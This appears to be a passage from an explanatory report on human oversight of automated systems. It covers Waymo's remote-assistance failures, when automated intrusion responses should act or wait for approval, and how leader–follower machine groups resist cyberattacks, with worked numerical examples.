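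Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a fault that made stopped cars set off again before a bus had turned off its signals. Waymo said an update had reached all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, two months before the Austin case. NHTSA is now examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported violations came after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

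### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the blackout caused a surge in these requests, and that the backlog delayed answers and worsened congestion.

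Residents saw cars stop in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so this total may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

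A rough calculation shows how a shared cause can overwhelm a team that normally has time to spare. If 1,500 requests arrived together and all 70 assistants worked on nothing else, they would need about 11 minutes to clear the queue at an assumed 30 seconds per answer. At 2 minutes per answer, which is plausible for a car stuck in gridlock, they would need about 43 minutes. Each car would then drive to the next dark signal, where it might ask again. The figure of 70 is from February, and staffing in December may have been different.

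Sharing assistants between cities normally shortens waits, but it helps less when a single event makes hundreds of cars send the same request. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for firefighters and police when they most needed to reach the company. A separate team for the hotline would have kept the cars' requests from delaying those calls.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a shortage of staff alone would. He also noticed cars blocking one another, so answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time. The first car to ask for help might be unable to move until someone had freed the third.

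The cars' fallback was also inadequate. A car that gets no answer can reasonably stop if it can pull over, but many stopped where they blocked traffic. Smith argues that a system that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, may deserve to be classed as level 3. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune that the blackout appeared to reveal an "operational management failure", not a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

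Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes address the cause of the backlog, but people have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake when cars send fewer requests. The 7,000 crossings suggest that this trade-off is reasonable at dark signals.

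The next event that makes many cars ask for help at once may be an earthquake or a flood, and the cars have no such update for those. A more general safeguard is to reduce the number of cars on the road when assistants fall behind. Zoox says it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. It works best to start removing cars early, because a car already stuck in traffic can't easily leave the road. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity.

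### Rules for remote assistants

Matthew Wansley, a law professor, argues that people who help driverless cars from a distance have a safety-critical role whether or not they can steer. Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his essay, which proposes that regulators look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm but let companies decide how to manage them. He suggests three tools:

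- **Adversarial audits.** An auditor could send assistants difficult scenes, including a school bus whose signals are hard to see, and count the wrong answers.
- **Emergency simulations.** A company could have to show how long its cars would wait if hundreds of them asked for help at once.
- **Emergency geofencing.** A digital boundary would keep cars out of an area affected by a fire or blackout.

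The examples are illustrations and do not come from the abstract. The first two tools would test for the weaknesses seen in Austin and San Francisco, which an audit of written procedures could easily miss. A geofence might have kept more cars from entering the blackout area, but it would not have freed those already inside.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, but NHTSA has some influence through individual permissions. Its exemption for Zoox's robotaxis expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the agency said it was developing standards and tests for how driverless cars behave on the road, which it hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Tests of the car alone could miss a mistake like the one in Austin,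 where the car stopped correctly and then followed bad advice.

A bill introduced in Congress the same month would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

California goes further. Zoox says its training and monitoring of assistants meet requirements set by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. A state law, AB 1777, covers communication with emergency crews and geofences around emergency scenes. The department can also restrict a service, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls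 Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

It is less clear who is legally responsible for bad advice. Some state laws define the automated system as the driver, so the assistant's legal position is uncertain when their answer changes what the car does. Yoshida discusses this with a lawyer in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*.

A revised Washington, DC, bill from November 2026 would let the city restrict remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set how many cars each may handle (Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A maximum number of cars per person is easy to check, but the same number could be easily manageable on a quiet day and far too high in a blackout. A limit on how long cars wait for an answer, tested under a simulated surge, would better protect the people stuck behind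 the waiting cars.

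## Approving and reversing automated responses to network intrusions

A driverless car that needs advice can usually stop and wait for it, but an attacker inside a computer network keeps going while a security analyst decides what to do. Yet the usual defence, cutting machines off from the network, does harm if the alarm is false. Designers of *intrusion response*, meaning action taken against such an attacker, therefore have to decide which actions software may take without prior approval.

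### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks and deals with them. Suppose a hospital receptionist opens a phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to trick the reader), and its attachment gives an attacker control of the receptionist's laptop. The division of work below is based on *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025).

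| Stage | At the hospital | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors record the laptop contacting an unknown server | Collect logs, match known attack patterns, flag unusual behaviour | Choose what to monitor, adjust the detection rules |
| Triage | The centre works out whether the alert is real and urgent | Group and score alerts, dismiss obvious false alarms | Judge ambiguous alerts |
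| Response | The centre isolates the laptop and resets the password | Run a playbook, a fixed sequence of actions | Choose between remedies, weigh the effect on patients |
| Recovery | Staff rebuild the laptop and reconnect it | Restore systems, draft the report | Confirm that the attacker has gone |

In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues sorted 29 tasks in a security operations centre by the thinking, attention and coordination they need. They found that extracting data and executing a chosen action are good candidates for automation, while planning a response and selecting remedies need slow, attentive thinking by several people. A human who has to approve an automated response therefore gets the hardest part of the work, often with the least time to do it.

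People also can't review every alert. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If an analyst spent 142 seconds on each, the average time in one of the experiments below, a day's alerts would take 177 hours, or 22 eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to discard most alerts before anyone sees them, and people who approve responses can't catch an attack that the software has dismissed.

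### Act first or ask first

Let p be the probability that an attack is real, L the extra loss if the software waits for a person's answer, and C the cost of a wrongful response. Acting at once costs C if the alarm is false, which averages (1 − p) × C. Waiting costs L if the attack is real, which averages p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

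act at once if p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose, using invented costs, that waiting would cost the hospital 50,000 if the attack is real. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs 10,000, so the software should act at once if the probability of a real attack is above 17%. Wrongly isolating a hospital server costs 40,000, which raises the threshold to 44%. It can therefore be right to isolate a laptop even when the alarm is probably false.

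The loss from waiting depends on how quickly someone answers. If an attack does 1,000 worth of damage a minute, L is 50,000 when an answer takes 50 minutes and 5,000 when it takes 5. The faster answer raises the laptop's threshold from 17% to 67%. A centre with an analyst at the screen can reasonably ask about most laptops, but at three in the morning the wait may do too much damage, so a single fixed threshold is probably wrong for one of these situations.

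The hardest number to get is p, because a tool's severity score is not a probability and real attacks are rare among alerts. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of a working security centre in which only 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks. Suppose a further check passes 90% of the real alerts and 0.1% of the false ones. An alert that passes still has only about an 8% chance of being real, which is too low for the software to isolate even the laptop without human approval.

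A security team can estimate a rule's false alarms by running it without letting it block anything. Microsoft recommends doing this for 30 days with new blocking rules in its security software, according to Prinos and Brush. A month is long enough to show how often a rule would have interrupted legitimate work, but it may include no real attacks, so the trial gives little evidence of how many the rule would catch.

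The formula also assumes that the person answers correctly. If analysts sometimes reject real alarms, asking them does more harm than L accounts for, and if they approve false ones, the benefit is smaller than C. Their time is best used on cases where their answer could change the decision. *Boosting Cyber Resilience with Human-in-the-loop AI* (Dán, 2024) describes one proposed method that sends people the most ambiguous alerts, and another that sends those whose investigation would most reduce uncertainty about how far an attacker has got. Both methods account for the chance that the investigator is wrong.

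### Reversing a response

Fast reversal lowers the cost of a mistake. Suppose the server's 40,000 comes from a four-hour outage at 10,000 an hour. If an analyst can check the case and reconnect the server within 30 minutes, C falls to 5,000 and the threshold drops from 44% to 9%. An organisation that can reverse responses faster can therefore let its software act at a lower threshold. This works only if the harm builds up gradually. If doctors need the server during an operation, most of the harm may come in the first few minutes, and reconnecting the server won't undo it.

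Designers should test reversal before relying on it. In the laboratory that Prinos and Brush used, a script could reconnect isolated machines, but someone had to release contained user accounts by hand in Microsoft's portal. If software contained 200 accounts in a few seconds, a person who took a minute to release each one would need more than three hours to release them all. The analyst also needs some evidence that an account is safe before releasing it, because releasing a compromised one lets the attacker back in.

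### Attackers who provoke a response

An attacker who learns what triggers an automated response can use it to do damage. For example, if a hospital's software locks an account after ten failed logins, someone could lock out every doctor by typing wrong passwords, without breaking into anything. Software that applies the act-or-ask rule to one alert at a time misses this danger, because locking one account seems minor even when locking 200 could close a ward.

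A cap on automated responses limits the damage they can do. The software might isolate up to five machines an hour before needing approval, and actions on some accounts and machines could always require it. But a real attack that spreads quickly produces the same burst of alerts, so the cap can also delay the response to it. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger an urgent call to a person instead of just adding more requests to a queue. Dán lists how well such systems hold up against attackers who adapt to them as an open question in the field.

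### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues adapted the levels of driving automation to security work. In the terms used so far, their five levels are roughly:

| Level | What the AI does | The analyst's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: analysts read logs and block addresses themselves | Does the work |
| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | In the loop |
| 2 | Runs routine steps but waits for approval before critical ones, such as isolating an important server | In the loop for critical actions |
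| 3 | Removes phishing emails and isolates infected machines, and refers unclear cases to people | On the loop |
| 4 | Contains attacks, begins recovery and updates its own detection models | Over the loop |

(Mohsin and colleagues themselves class Level 2 as on the loop.)

They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

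The weights w₁ and w₂ set the influence of complexity and risk. Trust depends on the quality of the AI's explanations, its past performance and its uncertainty. Human involvement is 1 minus autonomy.

The formula oddly gives an autonomy of 1 whenever trust is complete, however risky the task is. With both weights at 1, a task of maximum complexity and risk and no trust gets an autonomy of −1, which is below the bottom of the scale. The formula also leaves out the harm that waiting could cause and whether anyone could reverse the action, the two things that matter most in choosing whether to act or ask. The levels are useful for describing a system, but the formula should not be used to decide what software may do to a hospital server.

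Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with a case study in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The range used 55 virtual machines to imitate a port. Attackers falsified readings from the depth sensors that guide ships, interfered with a conveyor belt for iron ore and tried to derail an autonomous train. The defenders had an assistant called CyberAlly, built on one of OpenAI's language models. It started at Level 1, moved to Level 2 and reached Level 3 for low-risk tasks.

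The reported improvements are large:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were false | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets (case records) created automatically | 10% | 75% |

But these are before-and-after figures, and the study describes no comparison group that defended against the same attacks without the assistant. The teams may also have improved with practice, and CyberAlly had been trained on data from five exercises in the same programme. The case study therefore shows that people can work with such an assistant at Levels 1 and 2, but it gives only a little evidence about Level 3 and does not test Level 4.

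Analysts sometimes reversed blocks that CyberAlly had made unintentionally, but the study also doesn't report how many there were or how long each lasted, which are the figures an overseer most needs. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers before it suggested an inspection. Cutting off equipment that controls a moving train is hard to call low-risk, even if it was the right decision.

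### Experiments with people

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model helps non-experts recognise attacks. In one task, 34 people each classified six emails as phishing or legitimate, three alone and three with help from Llama 2, a small open model. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background each judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with GPT-4. None of the participants was a professional analyst.

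*Precision* is the share of items people labelled as attacks that were actually attacks, and *recall* is the share of all attacks that people caught. F1 combines the two into one score, where 1 is the best possible.

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Model alone | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| | People alone | 73% | 91% | 0.81 |
| | People with the model | 77% | 94% | 0.84 |
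| Intrusion | Model alone | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| | People alone | 73% | 59% | 0.65 |
| | People with the model | 78% | 75% | 0.77 |

In both tasks, people working with the model had a higher F1 than either people or the model alone. This would be synergy, which most of the experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues did not find, but the evidence is weak. Only two of the four traffic samples were intrusions, so the model's 50% recall apparently means it caught one and missed the other. Everyone also did the intrusion task alone first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

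The model's advice did more good than harm. In the intrusion task, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 14 times and a right answer to a wrong one 5 times. They also kept a wrong answer 6 times when the model was right. In the phishing task, these counts were 14, 3 and 8. The odds that people followed the model's advice on an email were almost five times as high when the advice sounded definite. A centre that wants its analysts to question an AI assistant should therefore check that the assistant's advice sounds certain only when the evidence justifies it.

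Analysts may also need help finding the relevant evidence. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that selects which information about an alert to look at, such as packet counts or timing. Most of their results come from simulations in which programs, trained by trial and error on two public sets of network data, played the analysts. The assistant learned from those programs' choices and raised their F1 scores by 2.5% on one set and 9% on the other. This is evidence that the method can improve another program, but not that it helps human analysts.

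A separate study had 13 human participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the information, no assistant | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the information the assistant chose | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The assistant's choice, which people could change | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

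The assistant's selection raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, harmless traffic that the AI had mistaken for an attack. Nobody recognised these false alarms without the selection, and about half did with it. Such false alarms lead to wrongful responses, so the result is encouraging, but it depends on very few alerts. The benefit disappeared when people could change the selection, perhaps because beginners could not tell which extra information mattered, or because this condition always came last, when people may have been tired.

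An analyst's habits may matter as much as the evidence on the screen. In a simulated alert-sorting task, Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, found that some people came to accept the AI's recommendations almost automatically, a form of automation bias, while others kept checking and overriding them even after they had become accurate. They attribute the difference largely to whether people met errors early on, but they also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors alone can't explain it. The safer conclusion is that some analysts settle into a habit and don't revise it when the system changes.

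There is less evidence about AI agents that defend a network themselves than about systems that advise analysts. At a 2022 NATO exercise in Estonia, six teams defended networks that supported simulated power grids, and three teams chosen at random had an autonomous defence agent. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) measured how long the systems stayed up, asked the teams for their assessments, and concluded that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators both needed more work. Random assignment strengthens the comparison, but with three teams in each group, one unusually skilled team could decide the result.

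Cleotilde Gonzalez's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University studies the same question in simulated defence games. Du, Prebot and Gonzalez compared human defenders with an agent modelled on human learning on the same task in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*. Such a comparison can show whether the agent decides like a person, but not whether the two would work well together. The laboratory has since evaluated agents in mixed teams, in a 2025 paper listed in its newsletter (DDMLab, 2025).

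In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 people recruited online played 40 rounds of a game in which they defended a six-node network. Half of them saw a model's estimates of where the attacker would go next. The person made the final choice in every round, so this experiment too tested advice and does not show whether people can stop an agent that acts first.

### Which system acted?

Many organisations already use *endpoint detection and response* tools, which monitor individual computers and can block activity on them before a person responds. Several leading products now make some of these blocking decisions automatically, alongside the rules customers set. If an organisation adds an AI agent to manage those rules, two automated systems are defending the same network.

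Prinos and Brush examined this combination in a laboratory network of eight machines. An automated attack tool called NodeZero repeatedly broke in. Between attacks, a defence agent based on a language model chose which blocking rules to switch on in Microsoft Defender XDR. Defender's own automated response stayed at its default setting of full automation.

Of the 4,758 blocks recorded after the agents began changing rules, 51 (about 1%) came from those rules, and Defender's own automation made the rest. Anyone who looked only at the total could have credited the agents with most of the blocking, which Defender did. The agents' share ranged from none of the blocks in one trial to 71% in another, where Defender's automation had acted only twice.

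Even the 51 blocks are doubtful evidence that the agents stopped attacks. One rule, meant to prevent password theft, fired mostly on ordinary Windows activity. Blocks by the agents' two main rules were also logged a median of 8 to 24 minutes away from the matching attack step, partly because Defender reports repeated events from the same process only once an hour. An analyst reading the log would struggle to tell which action triggered which block.

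Defender's behaviour also changed without anyone altering its settings. It recorded 111 containment events during a test attack on 18 May and 991 during another two days later. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain the increase, even if Microsoft had not changed the product. They had raised the machines' risk ratings, and the counts were much lower once the researchers began clearing them between experiments. An ordinary company also builds up old alerts, so its software may become more aggressive without anyone deciding that it should.

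Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero. They tested one product in one small network, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere. Attributing actions is probably a more general problem, since it is difficult whenever two systems can take similar actions and the log doesn't clearly show which one acted.

This matters for controllability because an analyst has to know what acted in order to stop it. Suppose a doctor can't open patient files. The analyst switches off the rule that the agent added last night, but the doctor still can't open them because Defender has contained the doctor's account. The hospital has also lost a rule that may have been useful. The ISO/IEC specification lists the ability to observe a system's state as part of controllability, and here the analyst can't observe which system is responsible.

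A buyer can reduce the problem by requiring every automated action to be logged with the system that took it, the rule or model behind it, the time and how to undo it. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the agent's blocks alongside the product's own, and checking both against the attacker's records where possible. Those records are available in a test attack but not in a real one, so a centre should use a test to find out whether its staff can name the system behind a block and reverse it.

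### Which responses leave time for approval?

A NodeZero attack on the laboratory network took about one to two hours. NodeZero made roughly 2,400 recorded moves over 20 attacks, or about 120 per attack, which is one every 30 to 60 seconds. While an analyst spent 142 seconds judging an alert, it could make two to five more moves. The eight-hour response time in the port exercise before CyberAlly was introduced would be far too slow for such an attack, and even 90 minutes might be too late.

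These speeds come from a commercial testing tool in a small network built to be attacked, so they are only a rough guide to how fast criminals act. Criminals may be faster or may wait for weeks. Mohsin and colleagues cite an IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. When an attack goes unnoticed for that long, a few minutes for approval would make little difference.

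The time available to respond is also shorter than the attack. If the first convincing alert comes 20 minutes into an hour-long attack, and the attacker steals an administrator's password at 35 minutes, the centre has 15 minutes to prevent the theft. That is enough for an analyst who is free to look at the alert, but perhaps not if the approval request has to wait in a queue and then go to a manager.

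The act-or-ask rule suggests different defaults for different responses. Those below are judgements and would need adjusting to an organisation's own costs.

| Response | If the alarm is false | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a phishing email from inboxes | Someone misses a message until staff restore it | Act first |
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work | Act first, with a review within minutes |
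| Suspend an administrator's account | The centre may lose someone who could reverse other actions | Ask a second administrator, with a short deadline |
| Isolate a hospital server | Wards lose access to records | Ask, but act at the deadline if p is still above the threshold |
| Wipe and rebuild a machine | The hospital loses data and evidence | Always ask |

Wiping a machine can wait for approval because isolating it first keeps the attacker from using it. Software can therefore take a minor, reversible step immediately, which gives people time to decide on a more disruptive one. At the hospital, the software would isolate the receptionist's laptop within seconds, and an analyst could then spend an hour finding out whether the attacker had reached the server.

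## Steering a group of machines that is under attack

In this field, *containment* means keeping follower machines inside the area their leaders span. It does not mean locking an AI in or cutting a hacked computer off from a network. On flat ground, this area is what a rubber band stretched around the leaders would enclose, called the convex hull.

*Containment Control of Linear Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Leaders of Bounded Inputs* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical use of containment control, in which a few vehicles have sensors that detect hazards and the others, the followers, stay safe by remaining in the area the equipped vehicles mark out. The followers can also carry people. *An Output Containment Approach to Cooperative Control* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) proposes surrounding human-driven vehicles with driverless ones, for example to protect a motorcade.

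Because the machines move in response to one another, an attacker who takes over one can also displace others. (Groups of AI agents can mislead each other too, but they exchange text instead of positions and need different safeguards.)

### Why the operator steers only the leaders

According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the effort of commanding robots that work independently grows in proportion to their number. The paper cites earlier work in which one operator could command between eight and twelve. The job is harder when the robots have to coordinate. If two vehicles are pushing the corners of a box, for example, the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. If some robots act as leaders, the operator can give the same few commands whether there are 6 followers or 60, because the followers work out their own movements.

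Driving leader robots by hand may become cumbersome as the swarm grows, as *Human-guided Swarms* (2024) warns. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* describes a trade-off. The swarm may become more vulnerable to noise if the other robots recognise the leaders and obey them, but the operator's commands may spread too slowly if the leaders affect only the robots around them. *Control of swarms with multiple leader agents* tested a design in which the leaders change during the task. During an attack, this could let the operator replace a captured leader.

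### The rule that keeps followers inside

Suppose an operator steers two leader vehicles along a road, and the ground between them is free of mines. The rear leader is at 0 metres and the front leader at 10. Two followers link them in a chain. Follower A receives the positions of the rear leader and follower B, and B receives the positions of A and the front leader. Each follower moves towards its neighbours, meaning the machines whose positions it receives:

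velocity of a follower = sum of (neighbour's position − own position) over all its neighbours

A follower 3 metres behind its only neighbour moves forward at 3 metres per second. A follower with two neighbours stops halfway between them. A therefore settles at 3.3 metres, halfway between the rear leader and B, and B settles at 6.7 metres.

For larger groups, engineers find the resting positions with the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix that records which machines receive which positions. In each follower's row, its own entry is its number of neighbours, and each neighbour's entry is −1. The followers' rows for the convoy are:

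| | A | B | Rear leader | Front leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Call the two follower columns L₁ and the two leader columns L₂. The followers come to rest where:

followers' positions = −L₁⁻¹L₂ × leaders' positions

Here −L₁⁻¹L₂ has the rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), so A settles at 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 3.3 metres. If the operator moves the front leader to 16 metres, A settles at 5.3 metres and B at 10.7 metres, with the same weights.

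The method works only if every follower can be reached from a leader through a chain of links. Li and colleagues use a result for followers that exchange positions in both directions. If the condition holds, no entry in −L₁⁻¹L₂ is negative and each row adds up to 1. Each follower's resting place is then a weighted average of the leaders' positions, which can't lie outside the area they span. A follower with no route from any leader has no information about where that area is. (The same mathematics describes how opinions settle in a group where a few people never change their minds, as *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains.)

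Containment doesn't guarantee that the operator can steer the followers. If B stops receiving the front leader's position, both followers drift to 0 metres and stay beside the rear leader. They still have a route from a leader and are still contained, but moving the front leader no longer affects them.

The followers also reach their resting positions only if the leaders stand still. If both leaders drive at 5 metres per second, each follower trails its resting position by 5 metres, which puts A 1.7 metres behind the rear leader and off the cleared ground. Li and colleagues add a second term to the rule to compensate for the leaders' movement. The exact form of this term makes the commands switch rapidly back and forth, so they also offer a smoother version that leaves a small error.

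### How one attack moves several machines

*Resilient Output Containment Control of Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems Against Composite Attacks* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of attack. The table shows how an example of each would affect the convoy, with the leaders at 0 and 10.

| Attack | In the convoy | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation: distort a machine's motor commands | A false push adds 12 metres per second to A's velocity | 11.3 | 10.7 |
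| False data: distort what machines tell each other | A receives a position for B that is 12 metres too far forward | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Camouflage: pose as a leader | A also receives the position of a fake leader at 40 metres | 18 | 14 |
| Denial of service: cut communication | B stops receiving the front leader's position | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the push moves A forward by 8 metres and B by 4, and both end up beyond the front leader. Nobody has tampered with B, but it leaves the safe area because it correctly follows a neighbour that an attacker has moved.

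An alarm that sounds only when a machine leaves the area would miss smaller attacks. A push of 9 instead of 12 leaves both followers inside, at 9.3 and 9.7 metres, but only a third of a metre apart. The operator also can't recognise an attack from a follower's position alone, because B ends up at 10.7 metres both after the push of 12 and after the operator moves the front leader to 16. A useful display would therefore show where each follower should settle as well as where it is.

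The operator could undo the push of 12 by moving the rear leader to −12, which brings the followers back to 3.3 and 6.7. But this requires knowing the size of the push, sends the rear leader onto ground that may be mined, and stops working as soon as the attacker changes the push.

GPS jamming brought down 46 drones during a show in Hong Kong, according to a news report cited in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). Jamming blocks the satellite signal, whereas *spoofing* replaces it with a false one, so a spoofed drone may keep flying normally towards the wrong place.

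### Estimating the attack and cancelling it

In one defence, the controller compares how a machine moves with how it should move, attributes the difference to the attack and adds an opposite command. If the controller estimates the push on A at 11 when it is actually 12, a push of 1 remains, and A ends up only 0.7 metres from its proper place.

*Resilient Output Containment under Undisclosed Leader Dynamics and Actuator Attacks* (Nematollahi, Khorasani and Meskin, 2026) combines this with a way of stopping the attack from spreading. The followers exchange the target positions their software calculates, not their actual positions. In the convoy, B would respond to A's target of 3.3 metres even while an attacker was pushing A forward. But B would not react if A was about to hit it, so the vehicles would need separate collision avoidance.

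Nematollahi and colleagues simulated six quadrotor drones carrying hanging loads, with three moving leaders. The attacker reduced one drone's response to its proper commands to 5% and tried to steer it along a different path. With the defence, this drone stayed inside the leaders' area for the final 200 seconds of a 2,000-second run. Without the defence, it was at one point 7.6 kilometres from where it was with the defence. A second attacked drone strayed up to 7.2 metres outside the area, but an unattacked drone also strayed 5.1 metres. Most of the remaining error came from the drones' lag in following moving targets, not from the attack.

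The method requires the defender to keep some control over each machine, though 5% can be enough. It covers only attacks on the motors. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) study how to tolerate intrusions in groups that a person helps to control. Their method estimates false data in both motors and sensors, without assuming any limit on how large it is or how fast it changes. They too tested their method in a numerical simulation.

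Cui and colleagues move the calculations to a *twin layer*, a virtual copy of the group with better security. They assume that this layer resists false data and camouflage, so the control rules only have to handle denial of service and attacks on the motors. The followers then end up within a known distance of their intended positions. The twin layer's security is an assumption, so a buyer would need separate evidence for it.

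### Ignoring extreme values and learning to resist

A machine can also discard suspicious information. Suppose a follower receives the positions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40. Their average is 10.8, but it falls to 4 if the follower drops the highest and lowest values. In *Resilient Containment Under Time-Varying Networks With Relaxed Graph Robustness* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each follower similarly ignores the most suspicious values it receives.

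Dropping the highest and lowest values requires a denser network. A and B in the convoy have only two neighbours each, so they would have no neighbour's value left to use. Liao and colleagues reduce the number of links needed by designating a few machines as trusted. Ignoring a neighbour does not help a machine whose own motors are under attack.

This defence can conflict with human control. If the operator suddenly sends a leader far away to escape a fire, the leader's position may look like the outlier in the example, and the followers may ignore it. Making the leaders trusted would solve this problem but also make them the best targets for an attacker.

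In *Resilient Autonomous Control of Distributed Multiagent Systems in Contested Environments* (Moghadam and Modares, 2019), a machine looks for compromised neighbours only when its confidence value is low. It then excludes their data when learning to control itself. *Secure Formation Control of Multiagent System Against FDI Attack* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats learning as a game in which the controller acts to reduce a measure of poor performance, such as distance from the right formation, while a simulated attacker acts to increase it. This training prepares the controller for the worst attack in the model, but a real attacker may do something the model doesn't include.

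### A containment method with a person in the loop

*Resilient Human-in-the-Loop Containment of Multiagent Systems Against Actuator Fault Attack* (2025), from Beihang University in Beijing, combines estimation with learning and adds a human operator. The operator interacts with every machine, whereas in the convoy the operator steers only the leaders. Each machine's control input includes commands from the operator that the other machines cannot access.

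An estimator works out the unknown fault while the machines are running, so that the controller can compensate for it. The learned part has a separate task, finding the best control at each moment. In principle, solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives this control by balancing the cost of acting now against all later costs, but the equation is usually too hard to solve exactly for machines with complicated dynamics. The method approximates the solution with two learning components. A "critic" estimates the future cost, and an "actor" uses that estimate to improve the control.

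The paper mainly claims that the followers stay contained despite unknown disturbances that change over time. It reports that the error converged rapidly to nearly zero in numerical simulations and in a test with several drones. The drone test is a strength because much of the evidence for such defences comes from simulation alone.

These results measure only how closely the machines follow commands, so the error would be close to zero even if they followed a bad command perfectly. The estimator detects only faults in the machines, so it would miss an operator's mistake. The method also models the attack as an unknown fault, but unlike a worn motor, an attacker who understood the estimator could choose a signal to mislead it.

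### Reaction delays and several operators

Delay can turn a sensible correction into a harmful one, because the operator responds to where a machine was and not to where it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Coordination Control*, give a limit for machines that follow the neighbour rule using delayed positions. In the basic case of two-way links that all have the same delay, the machines reach agreement only if:

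delay < π ÷ (2 × largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian)

The largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the group reacts to differences in position. For the convoy, the largest eigenvalue of L₁ is 3, so the same calculation gives a limit of 0.52 seconds.

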